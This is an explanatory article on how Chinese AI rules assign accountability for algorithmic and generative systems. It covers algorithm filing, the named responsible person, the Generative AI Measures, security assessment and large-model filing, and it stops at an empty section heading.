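# How Chinese AI regulation assigns human accountability for algorithmic and generative systems

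## Accountability, oversight and the structure of Chinese AI rules

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, most of them written since 2021, and has no general AI act like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. Each rule covers one type of system or risk, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative models or companion chatbots. The rules generally make a company, and sometimes a named person inside it, answerable to the state for how the system behaves. They also require the company to test the system, file documents about it and monitor it after launch.

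If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a neighbour has a criminal record, the neighbour cannot sue the chatbot, because it has no legal personality. The company running the service did not write the statement, and probably no employee read it, but the company may still be liable. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a Chinese court, in a case about false information from an AI search function, refused to excuse the platform from liability for defamation merely because such systems are prone to fabrication.

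Human accountability is easy to confuse with human oversight. Accountability means that an identified person or company must answer for what an AI system does, whether or not anyone was watching it. Oversight is a person's actual ability to follow how the system is working and to override or stop it. Nobody oversaw the sentence about the neighbour, since the user was the first person to see it, but a court can still hold the company accountable. Oversight can also exist without accountability, as when a night-shift moderator has the power to switch a system off but doesn't have to answer to anyone if she fails to.

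A pending revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would separate accountability from oversight more sharply. The justice minister presented the draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in August 2026. Zhang and Peng (2026) report in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* that the manufacturer or importer would answer for a self-driving car's traffic violations. The car would first have to pass a test of whether it follows road rules, but the rule on violations would apply whether or not anyone could take the wheel.

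*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Tarun Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) argues that an institution using a model for a consequential decision must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. Penalizing a carmaker does not establish this kind of oversight, because a penalty does not specify who has either role. It gives the company a reason to build in some means of control, but the company may find it cheaper to pay, or may not know how to control the system at all.

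### The layers of Chinese rule-making

How much force a Chinese AI rule has depends on who issued it and on what higher authority it rests.

| Layer | Who issues it | AI example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Binding, and superior to every layer below |
| State Council regulation | The central government's cabinet | Regulations on network data security, in force since 2025 | Binding, within the limits of national law |
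| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies, often jointly | Generative AI Measures | Binding, with narrow powers to create new duties or penalties |
| National standard | The Standardisation Administration | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 | Binding if marked GB; recommended if marked GB/T |
| Policy opinion | Ministries and agencies | Agent Opinions, on AI agents | A statement of policy, with no penalties of its own |

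Most AI-specific duties are in the middle of this table, which is a weakness. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot reduce citizens' rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a national law or a State Council measure. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can provide only for a warning, public criticism or a limited fine when no higher-ranking legislation covers the conduct. The AI rules therefore rely on other laws for heavier penalties, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed moving algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

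The lower layers have more practical weight than their formal rank suggests. Chinese regulators consult recommended standards when they judge compliance, as Legal 500 notes, and one of these standards, GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI, includes guidance on completing the official filing. A company that ignores the standard may break no law and still have trouble getting its service approved. Prabhakar and colleagues are nonetheless right to warn against treating binding duties and voluntary guidance as interchangeable, since the guidance may be far more detailed and still carry no penalty.

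Local legislatures add their own rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes local AI ordinances as exploratory steps toward national regulation.

### The Cyberspace Administration and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator. It supervises online services, runs the filing and assessment procedures, and has written most of the AI rules. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, which records the statute's passage, lists that Party office as a principal drafter, alongside the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. The agency that enforces the departmental rules therefore also helped draft the law on which many of them are based.

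The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rarely acts alone. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and leads on ethics review. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences, while the State Administration for Market Regulation handles misleading claims and algorithmic discrimination against consumers. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, co-issued the Agent Opinions with the CAC and the industry ministry. Health and finance regulators retain authority over their own sectors. A medical chatbot could easily have to satisfy three or four of these bodies, and no single AI regulator has authority over them all.

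### Who carries the duties

Suppose a small firm built the chatbot on a larger company's model and distributed it through an app store. At least four parties could have contributed to the false criminal record.

The small firm is a provider, which in Chinese rules means whoever offers an AI service to the public. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The larger company may also be a provider under Chinese rules. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* translates the definition in the Generative AI Measures as including services offered "through providing programming interfaces or other means", so a developer that sells access to its model can still be covered. The same company may also be a technical supporter, with separate duties, under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the 2023 rules on AI-made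 and AI-altered media. Those provisions also require app stores to check that a synthetic-media app has completed its filing and security assessment, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

A user who asks an innocent question has done nothing wrong. If the user then posts the answer online to damage the neighbour, Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law applies, because it forbids anyone from using a network to infringe another person's reputation.

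Among these parties, the enterprise bears the main burden, called "primary responsibility" (*zhuti zeren*). Chinese officials also use the term in areas such as food safety and workplace safety. It requires a company to organise itself to prevent problems, by appointing responsible people, writing internal procedures and checking its own work, rather than wait for an inspector to find faults. The 2026 measures on ethics review apply it to universities, research institutes and companies, requiring those engaged in AI research and development to set up an ethics committee with independent staff and resources. The Cybersecurity Law similarly requires network operators to designate people responsible for cybersecurity.

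Primary responsibility lets the regulator inspect a company's procedures even where no victim has come forward, and a missing procedure can itself be an offence. It does not make the company liable for every bad output. Whether a victim gets compensation is a separate matter, and Chinese law has three routes by which someone may be held responsible.

Regulators can take administrative action with or without a complaint. Jin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, describes a Beijing company whose app, while running in the background, uploaded records of what users installed and deleted. The app also demanded unnecessary storage access when they used features such as uploading an AI avatar. The cyberspace authorities ordered the company to correct these practices, warned it and fined it. Regulators can also suspend a service, block it or blacklist the operator. In April 2026 the CAC began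 a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, which targeted missed filings and weak security review, among other problems. In June the CAC opened a public platform for complaints.

An injured person can sue the provider in a civil court, which will generally apply fault liability and ask whether the provider failed to take the care the law required. Criminal liability requires an offence in national law and usually intent, so it is more likely to apply to a fraudster who cloned a voice than to a provider whose model made an error. Administrative, civil and criminal liability can all apply to the same case. A fine paid to the state does not compensate the injured person, and a company that wins in court may still have to explain a missing filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

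### The public-opinion trigger

The Algorithm Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures require algorithm filing and security assessment only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already defined this phrase in their 2018 provisions on security assessment, which cover two categories of service. The first includes forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing, mini-programs and similar services, as well as any service with such functions attached. The second includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise the public to undertake particular activities.

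It is hard to say which services this test excludes. "Information sharing" could describe even a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, and would fit better if the chatbot had a button for posting answers to a public feed. The test specifies neither a number of users nor a measure of harm. By contrast, under the Companion Measures, the 2026 rules on emotionally interactive chatbots, having one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users can trigger an assessment. The CAC can apply the older wording to new kinds of service without amending the rules, but companies cannot be sure whether it covers them, so they have good reason to file when in doubt.

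The trigger also picks out systems by their power to influence or gather a crowd, which suggests what first worried the regulators. A video-sharing app with harmless content may therefore fall within it, while a private tool that misjudges medical scans may not. This hardly matters for the neighbour, because the trigger imposes filing and assessment duties, and a provider outside its scope can still be sued for defamation.

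A second limit is that the Generative AI Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering the service to the public in China. A bank can test a model in its laboratory, or give its staff a drafting assistant, without filing it under those Measures. However, DLA Piper warns that "the public" has a very wide interpretation, which narrows the exclusion. The bank must also still follow the laws on personal information and cybersecurity, and even purely internal research can come under ethics review. But because the exclusion removes the pre-launch check, a powerful system used only inside a company may run without one.

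### From the first rules to late 2026

Most of the dates below come from DLA Piper. The date of the court opinions comes from a newspaper article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, which Cowhig translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026).

- 1 November 2021: the Personal Information Protection Law takes effect.
- 1 March 2022: the Algorithm Provisions, on recommendation algorithms, take effect.
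- 10 January 2023: the Deep Synthesis Provisions take effect.
- 15 August 2023: the Generative AI Measures take effect.
- 1 September 2025: rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect.
- 1 January 2026: the amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect.
- 3 April 2026: the industry ministry and other departments issue trial measures on AI ethics review.
- 8 May 2026: the CAC and two other bodies issue the Agent Opinions.
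- 15 July 2026: the Companion Measures take effect.
- 7 September 2026: the Supreme People's Court issues opinions on deciding AI disputes.
- September 2026: the cybersecurity standards committee publishes Framework 3.0, a non-binding guide to AI safety governance.

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added AI by name to China's basic cybersecurity statute. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* traces the new article to requests from Standing Committee members, local governments and the public. Article 20, as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, commits the state to support basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The state also "improves AI ethical norms" and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Under a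 second paragraph, the state supports the use of AI for cybersecurity.

The state is the grammatical subject of every clause in that article, which places no duty on providers and gives the neighbour no claim. The article is useful as a foundation that later rules can cite, and Zou sees it as statutory confirmation of principles that had been scattered across departmental rules.

The same amendment raised penalties elsewhere in the law. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) where the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in especially grave cases. These fines apply to failures of network security, and it is not clear that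 an invented criminal record would count as one.

A comprehensive AI law has been on the agenda for more than three years. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) records that the State Council announced that it intended to work towards one a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Scholars have since written drafts, none of which has legal force. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities. Another, from China University of Political Science and Law, would grade duties by risk and set out liability more fully.

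Official statements in 2026 became more supportive of a comprehensive AI law, but no bill followed. In March the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, as CGTN (2026) reported. In May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law, but the Standing Committee's own plan listed AI among the preparatory projects, to be deliberated if circumstances allowed. On 3 November an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and the ratification of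 an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law, and the government has not published a draft.

Zhi defends the slow approach. He thinks narrow rules can fit very different industries better than one broad statute, and that court cases and local experiments will give the drafters of any eventual statute material to work from. He also lists the division of responsibility between developers, providers and users as one of the gaps that legislation still has to fill. For now, if the small firm and the model company blame each other for the neighbour's criminal record, a court has to decide who is responsible using general law and a handful of departmental rules.

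## The algorithm filing of 2022 and its named responsible person

The Algorithm Provisions of 2022, which predate ChatGPT, were China's first binding rules written specifically for algorithms, and they created the filing procedure that later AI rules reuse. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the provisions dealt mainly with how recommendation systems spread information, but also with monopolistic platforms and dispatch software that put delivery drivers in danger.

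Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), in DigiChina's translation, uses "recommendation" broadly. It covers algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, or that dispatch work and make decisions. A food-delivery platform uses at least two of these types, since it picks restaurants to show to diners and assigns orders to riders.

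### What a provider must do

| Article | Duty of the provider | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Set up internal review and security procedures; employ specialised staff | Article 31: warning, then a possible fine |
| 8 | Regularly check algorithms, models, data and results | Article 31 |
| 17 | Let users switch off personalisation and delete the tags used to profile them | Article 31 |
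| 20 | Protect workers whom an algorithm manages | Article 32: whatever other laws provide |
| 21 | Not use algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices | Article 32 |
| 24 | File the algorithm and keep the filing current | Article 31 |
| 26 | Display the filing number | Article 31 |
| 27 | Carry out a security assessment | Article 32 |

Articles 24 and 27 apply only to services that meet the public-opinion trigger, and Article 26 only to providers that have completed a filing. The other duties in the table do not depend on the trigger. Article 7 makes the platform primarily responsible for the security of its algorithms. The platform must have enough qualified staff for the scale of the service, and procedures including those for reviewing how the algorithms work, ethics review and handling incidents. The article does not specify the number of staff or their qualifications.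 Article 8 bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

Under Article 17 the platform must offer diners either results that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If a diner turns them off, the platform must stop at once. Where an algorithm seriously affects users' rights and interests, the platform must also give an explanation and bear liability under the law. Turning recommendations off gives a diner some control over what she sees, but none over how the system treats anyone else. Article 11 requires the platform to have a mechanism for manual intervention, but its stated aim is the editorial one of filling front pages, trending lists and pop-ups with content that fits "mainstream value orientations".

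Four years later, some companies still gave users no way to disable personalised advertising. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that regulators told more than 1,000 companies and institutions to correct this or other faults. The campaign concerned personal information generally, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies follow Article 17.

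Article 20 requires the platform to protect riders' pay, rest and leave, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and decide rewards and penalties. It sets no limit on delivery times and gives riders no right to have a person reconsider a deduction. Regulators have addressed the details through campaigns. Cai's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* describes a campaign by four agencies, from November 2024 to February 2025, that covered harm to gig workers and price discrimination. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC told delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms to start trials of a "negative list" of algorithms. The agency announced initial results on 8 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative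 list of algorithms*.

The fines are small. Under Article 31, where no higher-ranking law applies, the regulator first issues a warning or public criticism and sets a deadline for correction. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, the regulator suspends updates to the service's information and imposes a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about US$14,000. A platform that forgot to file will therefore normally pay nothing if it files when told to. The Provisions set no fine for breaching the duty to riders, since Article 32 refers regulators to other legislation.

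### The steps of a filing

The law firm guide *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* (Wang and Yang) suggests that any service offering information to the public may have to file. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a company then submits. For the delivery platform, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The company opens a filing in the CAC's online system. It uploads its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative (the individual registered to act in the company's name), a signed letter of commitment, and the record or licence that websites and apps need to operate in mainland China.
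2. It names a person responsible for the algorithm and supplies that person's identity papers and proof of employment.
3. It describes the algorithm, including its purpose, data sources, model architecture, logic and risk controls. Sheehan and Du found that the system's user manual also asks for the name and source of every training dataset, and whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information.
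4. It completes a security self-assessment on a CAC template.
5. It describes the product: how a user reaches the algorithm, how many people use the service each month, what controls they have over personalisation and how the service protects minors.
6. It writes a short, non-technical text for publication.

There are seven self-assessment templates, one for each category of algorithm. All require measures to reduce risk and protect users' rights, but their other requirements differ. For its restaurant feed, the platform would have to explain how it manages the content and keeps it diverse. For its dispatch system, it would have to cover model security and the evaluation of decisions, a heading that appears in no other template. The templates for generative AI add data security.

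The platform must file within ten working days of starting the service. If the documents are complete, the cyberspace authorities must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. The platform then displays the number prominently in its app, with a link to the published information. It has ten working days to report any change in what it filed, and 20 working days to cancel the filing after the service closes. If it obtained the number with false documents, the authorities can revoke the filing under Article 33 and, in serious cases, impose the same fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

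Under these deadlines, a service could lawfully run for eight weeks before it had a number. Pi and colleagues nevertheless describe the Chinese system as "pre-market approval" and write that deployment without a number is illegal. That description fits the separate large-model filing better than the algorithm filing, which they call a "procedural check" when comparing the two. Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* considered the algorithm filing relatively easy and largely a formality. Its legal nature is also disputed in China. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that the law should treat filing as an administrative factual act, roughly one in which the authorities record information without granting permission.

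### What the register contains

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese register with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which central-government bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They read the legal texts, official guidance and submission templates for both systems and compared their aims, legal basis, scope, required information, publication and upkeep. They also analysed the published entries. Because they used only public material, they could see how the filing system is meant to operate but not what officials do with a submission. They did not try to judge whether either register is effective.

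As of November 2025, the Chinese register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. It started with a batch of 30 in August 2022 and grew quickly from mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. Services offering generative AI to users made up 67.3% of all entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20.0%. The remaining five categories, which include the feeds, rankings and dispatch systems that prompted the rules, accounted for about 13%, or roughly 740 entries.

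Of the entities that had filed, 76% had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Entries do not always correspond to distinct models. Bit Wise notes that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website, and again as technical support for business customers. The more demanding procedure for large models had produced far fewer filings, 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

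The public sees little of what companies submit. According to Pi and colleagues, public entries give the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, the main purpose and the filing number. The regulator keeps the self-assessment, the technical details and the list of datasets. Some early entries included short descriptions of how the algorithm worked, but Sheehan and Du found them almost empty. Weibo, a microblogging platform, explained its trending list with a formula an outsider could have guessed: the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. The CAC releases entries in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search the whole register has to assemble it first.

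The published fields do not include the responsible person's name. A rider who believes the dispatch system has cheated him can find out which company filed it, but not which employee the company named. Britain publishes far more, including the senior official responsible for each tool, but no regulator reviews the records. In their 2022 entry for a tool that predicts domestic abuse, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 nobody had added the assessment or recorded that the project was on hold.

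### Whether officials can check the filings

The Chinese system depends on officials reviewing material the public cannot see, and there are reasons to doubt that they can do so thoroughly. Article 25 ties acceptance to whether the documents are complete and does not mention accuracy. Companies write their own self-assessments and do not appear to give officials code or direct access to the algorithm, so a reviewer would often have no easy way to test a claim.

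The CAC may also lack expertise. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. This is a single anecdote from 2022 or earlier, and the agency may have learned a good deal since. But the number of filings has also grown. In 2024, when only 190 models had completed the large-model procedure, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings under it. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed submissions that both procedures require.

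Sheehan and Du reply that the register is a starting point. Before it existed, officials did not know which questions to ask. Even a skeletal filing shows them what information they lack and gives them a basis for demanding more. The CAC has since built on the register, extending it from recommendation systems to synthetic media and generative AI, and in 2025 adding requirements on labelling AI-generated content to the existing procedure. Pi and colleagues add that thin entries, taken together, show how fast generative AI is spreading, which companies dominate and where new risks may be emerging.

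This reply is convincing for some purposes. The CAC can map an industry as long as companies are truthful about who they are and what kind of system they run, which is fairly easy to check. But it can't tell whether a dispatch system gives riders enough time to deliver safely unless the technical part of the filing is accurate, and the doubts about verifying that part remain. A false self-assessment might still be useful after an accident, because regulators could compare the platform's written claims with what happened.

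### What happens to services that do not file

The clearest documented case dates from March 2026, when the city-level internet regulator in Sanya, Hainan, summoned a company that had offered a recommendation service without a security assessment or a filing. MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) reports that the regulator ordered the company to correct the faults at once, meet the assessment requirements and complete the filing by a deadline. The announcement did not name the company, and MLex's summary mentions no fine. The regulator faulted the company for failing to file before it offered the service, although Article 24 allows ten working days afterwards. Officials, at least in Sanya, seem to expect companies to file before launch.

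Losing access to an app store could hurt a company much more than the fine. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed non-compliant apps and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing a new one. Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that Huawei's store now checks generative AI filings and labels. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple gave developers a page to submit declarations about generative AI apps distributed in mainland China.

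Two much larger removals are weak evidence about algorithm filing. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. In its notice to developers, quoted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), the operator cited missing operating permits, including one from the industry ministry, and did not mention algorithm filing. In the first phase of the CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The targets included missing large-model filings, poor content filtering and missing labels, and the published total is not broken down by violation.

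Companies also have a financial reason to file, because several local governments pay subsidies for successful filings. Pi and colleagues give the example of Shenzhen, which offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. That is ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. The subsidies may explain part of the register's growth, in which case the number of entries is only a rough guide to how many systems people use.

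### What naming a person achieves

The requirement to name a person responsible for the algorithm comes from the filing system. The Algorithm Provisions do not mention such a person, and Article 24 lists the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the self-assessment and "other such information". The legal duties therefore belong to the company, and the warnings and fines in Article 31 apply to the provider.

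The filing gives the regulator a named person to contact when something goes wrong. Article 28 requires providers to keep network records, cooperate with inspections and supply technical support and data. An official who wants to know why the platform shortened its delivery times can ask for a particular employee, who cannot easily claim that another department is responsible for the algorithm. If that employee leaves, the company has ten working days to update the filing. Naming a responsible person may also change behaviour inside the company, since someone whose identity papers are on file with the CAC has a personal reason to ask the engineers what they have altered. This effect is plausible, but Pi and colleagues could not observe it.

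The name is much weaker evidence that anyone controls the system. Identity papers and proof of employment show that a person exists and works for the company, but not that she understands the dispatch model, sees its results in time or has the authority to stop it. A careful company would choose a senior engineer with the power to suspend the service, but another could choose a compliance officer who has never seen the code, and the two documents would look the same. Article 7 requires specialised staff but does not connect them to the named person or give her any powers.

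Being named in the filing does not make a person liable for whatever the algorithm does. Penalties on individuals come from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, allows fines on the people directly responsible for certain breaches, and Pi and colleagues note that responsible individuals can face criminal liability in extreme cases. When regulators punished three platforms in April 2026 for failing to label AI-generated content, they also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). In such a case, regulators would have to establish who was actually responsible. The person named in the filing and the manager who approved the change or ignored a warning would both be obvious candidates.

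## The 2023 generative AI rules and the security assessment

Algorithm filing began with systems that select from existing items, such as restaurants, videos and posts. The Generative AI Measures, issued by the CAC and six other bodies, determine who is responsible for content that a system generates itself. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

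### The provider as content producer

Chinese internet law traditionally distinguished producers of content from carriers, the services that only host or transmit it. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, explain that a producer is directly liable for content that infringes someone's rights, while a carrier is liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement. A forum where someone posts a lie about a neighbour is normally a carrier.

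Under Article 9 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers of generative AI services "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content in accordance with law", in the translation held by AGORA, a database of AI laws. According to Zou and Zhang, no earlier Chinese regulation had treated AI service providers as content producers. Providers also have the usual duties of a platform, such as removing illegal material and handling complaints. A firm whose chatbot invents a criminal record for someone therefore cannot defend itself to the regulator by saying that it only supplied a tool.

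Some Chinese commentators consider this double burden too heavy for a young industry, and others point out that earlier rules kept the two roles separate. Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that the provider shapes the answer through pre-training and fine-tuning, even though the user writes the prompt. Their argument is persuasive when the user asked an innocent question, but weaker when the user persistently prompted the model to produce defamatory content. The Measures partly account for such cases, since Article 4 also binds users.

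The words "in accordance with law" leave much undecided. Article 9 gives the provider a status but does not set compensation or establish whether the provider is liable without fault, so the courts have had to decide what that status means in a lawsuit.

### Duties from training to inspection

Under Article 7, a provider that trains a model must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. It needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. It must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 covers annotators, who label training examples by hand and whose judgements help teach a model what to say and what to refuse. The provider must give them clear rules and training, assess the quality of their work and check samples of it for accuracy.

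Suppose the neighbour reports the false answer. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, fix the fault, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. The small firm cannot retrain a model it can access only through a programming interface. It could block answers about the neighbour and ask the model company for a lasting correction, but the Measures do not divide these tasks between the two companies. The duty begins only when the provider discovers the content, so a provider that rarely checks for illegal content will have less to correct under Article 14, although it remains responsible as a producer under Article 9.

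Article 15 makes discovery more likely by requiring an accessible complaints channel with published procedures and response times. The provider chooses the response times. The channel must be open to the public, so the neighbour can complain without having used the chatbot. Users who break the law face warnings, restrictions or suspension under Article 14. Zou and Zhang criticise the Measures for giving these users no way to appeal if the provider makes a mistake.

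Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works, and to give officials technical support and data. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that meet the public-opinion trigger.

### What the regulators softened

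The CAC published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023, three months before the final text appeared. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
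| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth and accuracy | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| Illegal output | Provider prevents a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | No deadline, but provider must report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Every public service submits one to the CAC before launch | Services that meet the public-opinion trigger carry one out |
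| Research and internal use | No express exclusion | Excluded if the public gets no service |
| Users | Must give their real identity; provider may not profile them from their input | Registered users sign a service agreement; no ban on profiling |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in grave cases where no higher law applies | None under the Measures themselves |

The draft's requirement that output be true and accurate was the hardest to meet. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots, and no known way of training a language model guarantees that its output is always true. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) describes the revision as a move from prescribed outcomes to a standard based on process. A chatbot that gave the wrong year for a battle would have put its provider in breach of the draft, whereas under the final text the regulator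 would have to look at what the provider had done to prevent such errors. People whose reputations are harmed by false output lose less protection from the change, because Article 4 still forbids infringing anyone's reputation.

Several of the other concessions are smaller than they look. Article 7 still requires providers to use lawful data sources, although the Library of Congress noted that the final text no longer held them responsible for the legality of those sources. The draft's real-name rule referred to the Cybersecurity Law, so deleting it does not remove any duty that the law itself imposes. Slaughter and May point out that regulators can still fine providers under other legislation. The final text also made the rules stricter by adding a duty to report illegal output to the authorities.

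The change to the security assessment is harder to judge. The Library of Congress summarised the final Article 17 as requiring providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment, but the translated article requires them only to "carry out" one. Under that wording, a company could assess itself and keep the result ready for an inspector. In practice, companies that offer their own models to the public face a much more demanding review.

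### Large-model filing

This review is the large-model filing, which the CAC's notices call the filing of generative AI services. The sources Bit Wise consulted agreed that it is much harder than algorithm filing and that the authorities test the model directly over several rounds.

Pi and colleagues list what a company must supply. The identity papers and product details are the same as for an algorithm filing, but the self-assessment goes further into the security of the data and the model. There are four additional documents:

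- the service agreement that users accept;
- the rules given to annotators;
- the list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the set of questions used to test the model.

These materials let officials do more than read a description. For example, they can use the question set to repeat the company's own test and compare the results.

The company submits material online and deals in person with the local CAC office, which may ask for changes and test the model again. A filing by Mercedes-Benz shows the later stages. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that the city recommended the carmaker's virtual assistant for filing, and that the assistant then passed review by several national authorities, including the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

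This procedure has little legal basis. Article 17 mentions a security assessment and algorithm filing, but no separate procedure for large models. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the consultations with local offices. The Measures set no deadline for the review and no grounds for refusal. Article 23 deals with permits separately and requires them only where a law or State Council regulation does, which suggests that the drafters did not intend Article 17 to create a licence. Yet the Beijing government described the Mercedes-Benz model as "approved for operation", as if it were a licensed product.

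A company that fails the review may therefore find it hard to show that officials applied the wrong test or took too long. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed lawyers with direct experience of filings, whose accounts sometimes conflicted. A common complaint was that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. The national standard issued in 2025 made the technical requirements more predictable, but it does not regulate how officials conduct the review.

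The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest official count of filed generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex give the earlier totals.

| Date | Services that completed the filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
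| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, including three that run on phones and one offering human-like interaction. One of Bit Wise's lawyers already thought the CAC was overstretched in 2024, when far fewer models were on file. The authorities may have since hired more staff or become more efficient, but they may also be testing each model less thoroughly. The notice does not report how many applications were refused or withdrawn, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate.

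Applications that directly call a model already on file need only register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Pi and colleagues describe registration as simpler and generally requiring no substantive approval beforehand. The small firm with the chatbot would probably take this route. The CAC requires applications already in use to display the underlying model's name and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product page, so the neighbour could find out which company's model produced the false record. Companies that use another company's model sometimes still go through the full procedure, as Mercedes-Benz did for its assistant, which draws on Skylark, a model from the video company Douyin.

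### The tests in the national standard

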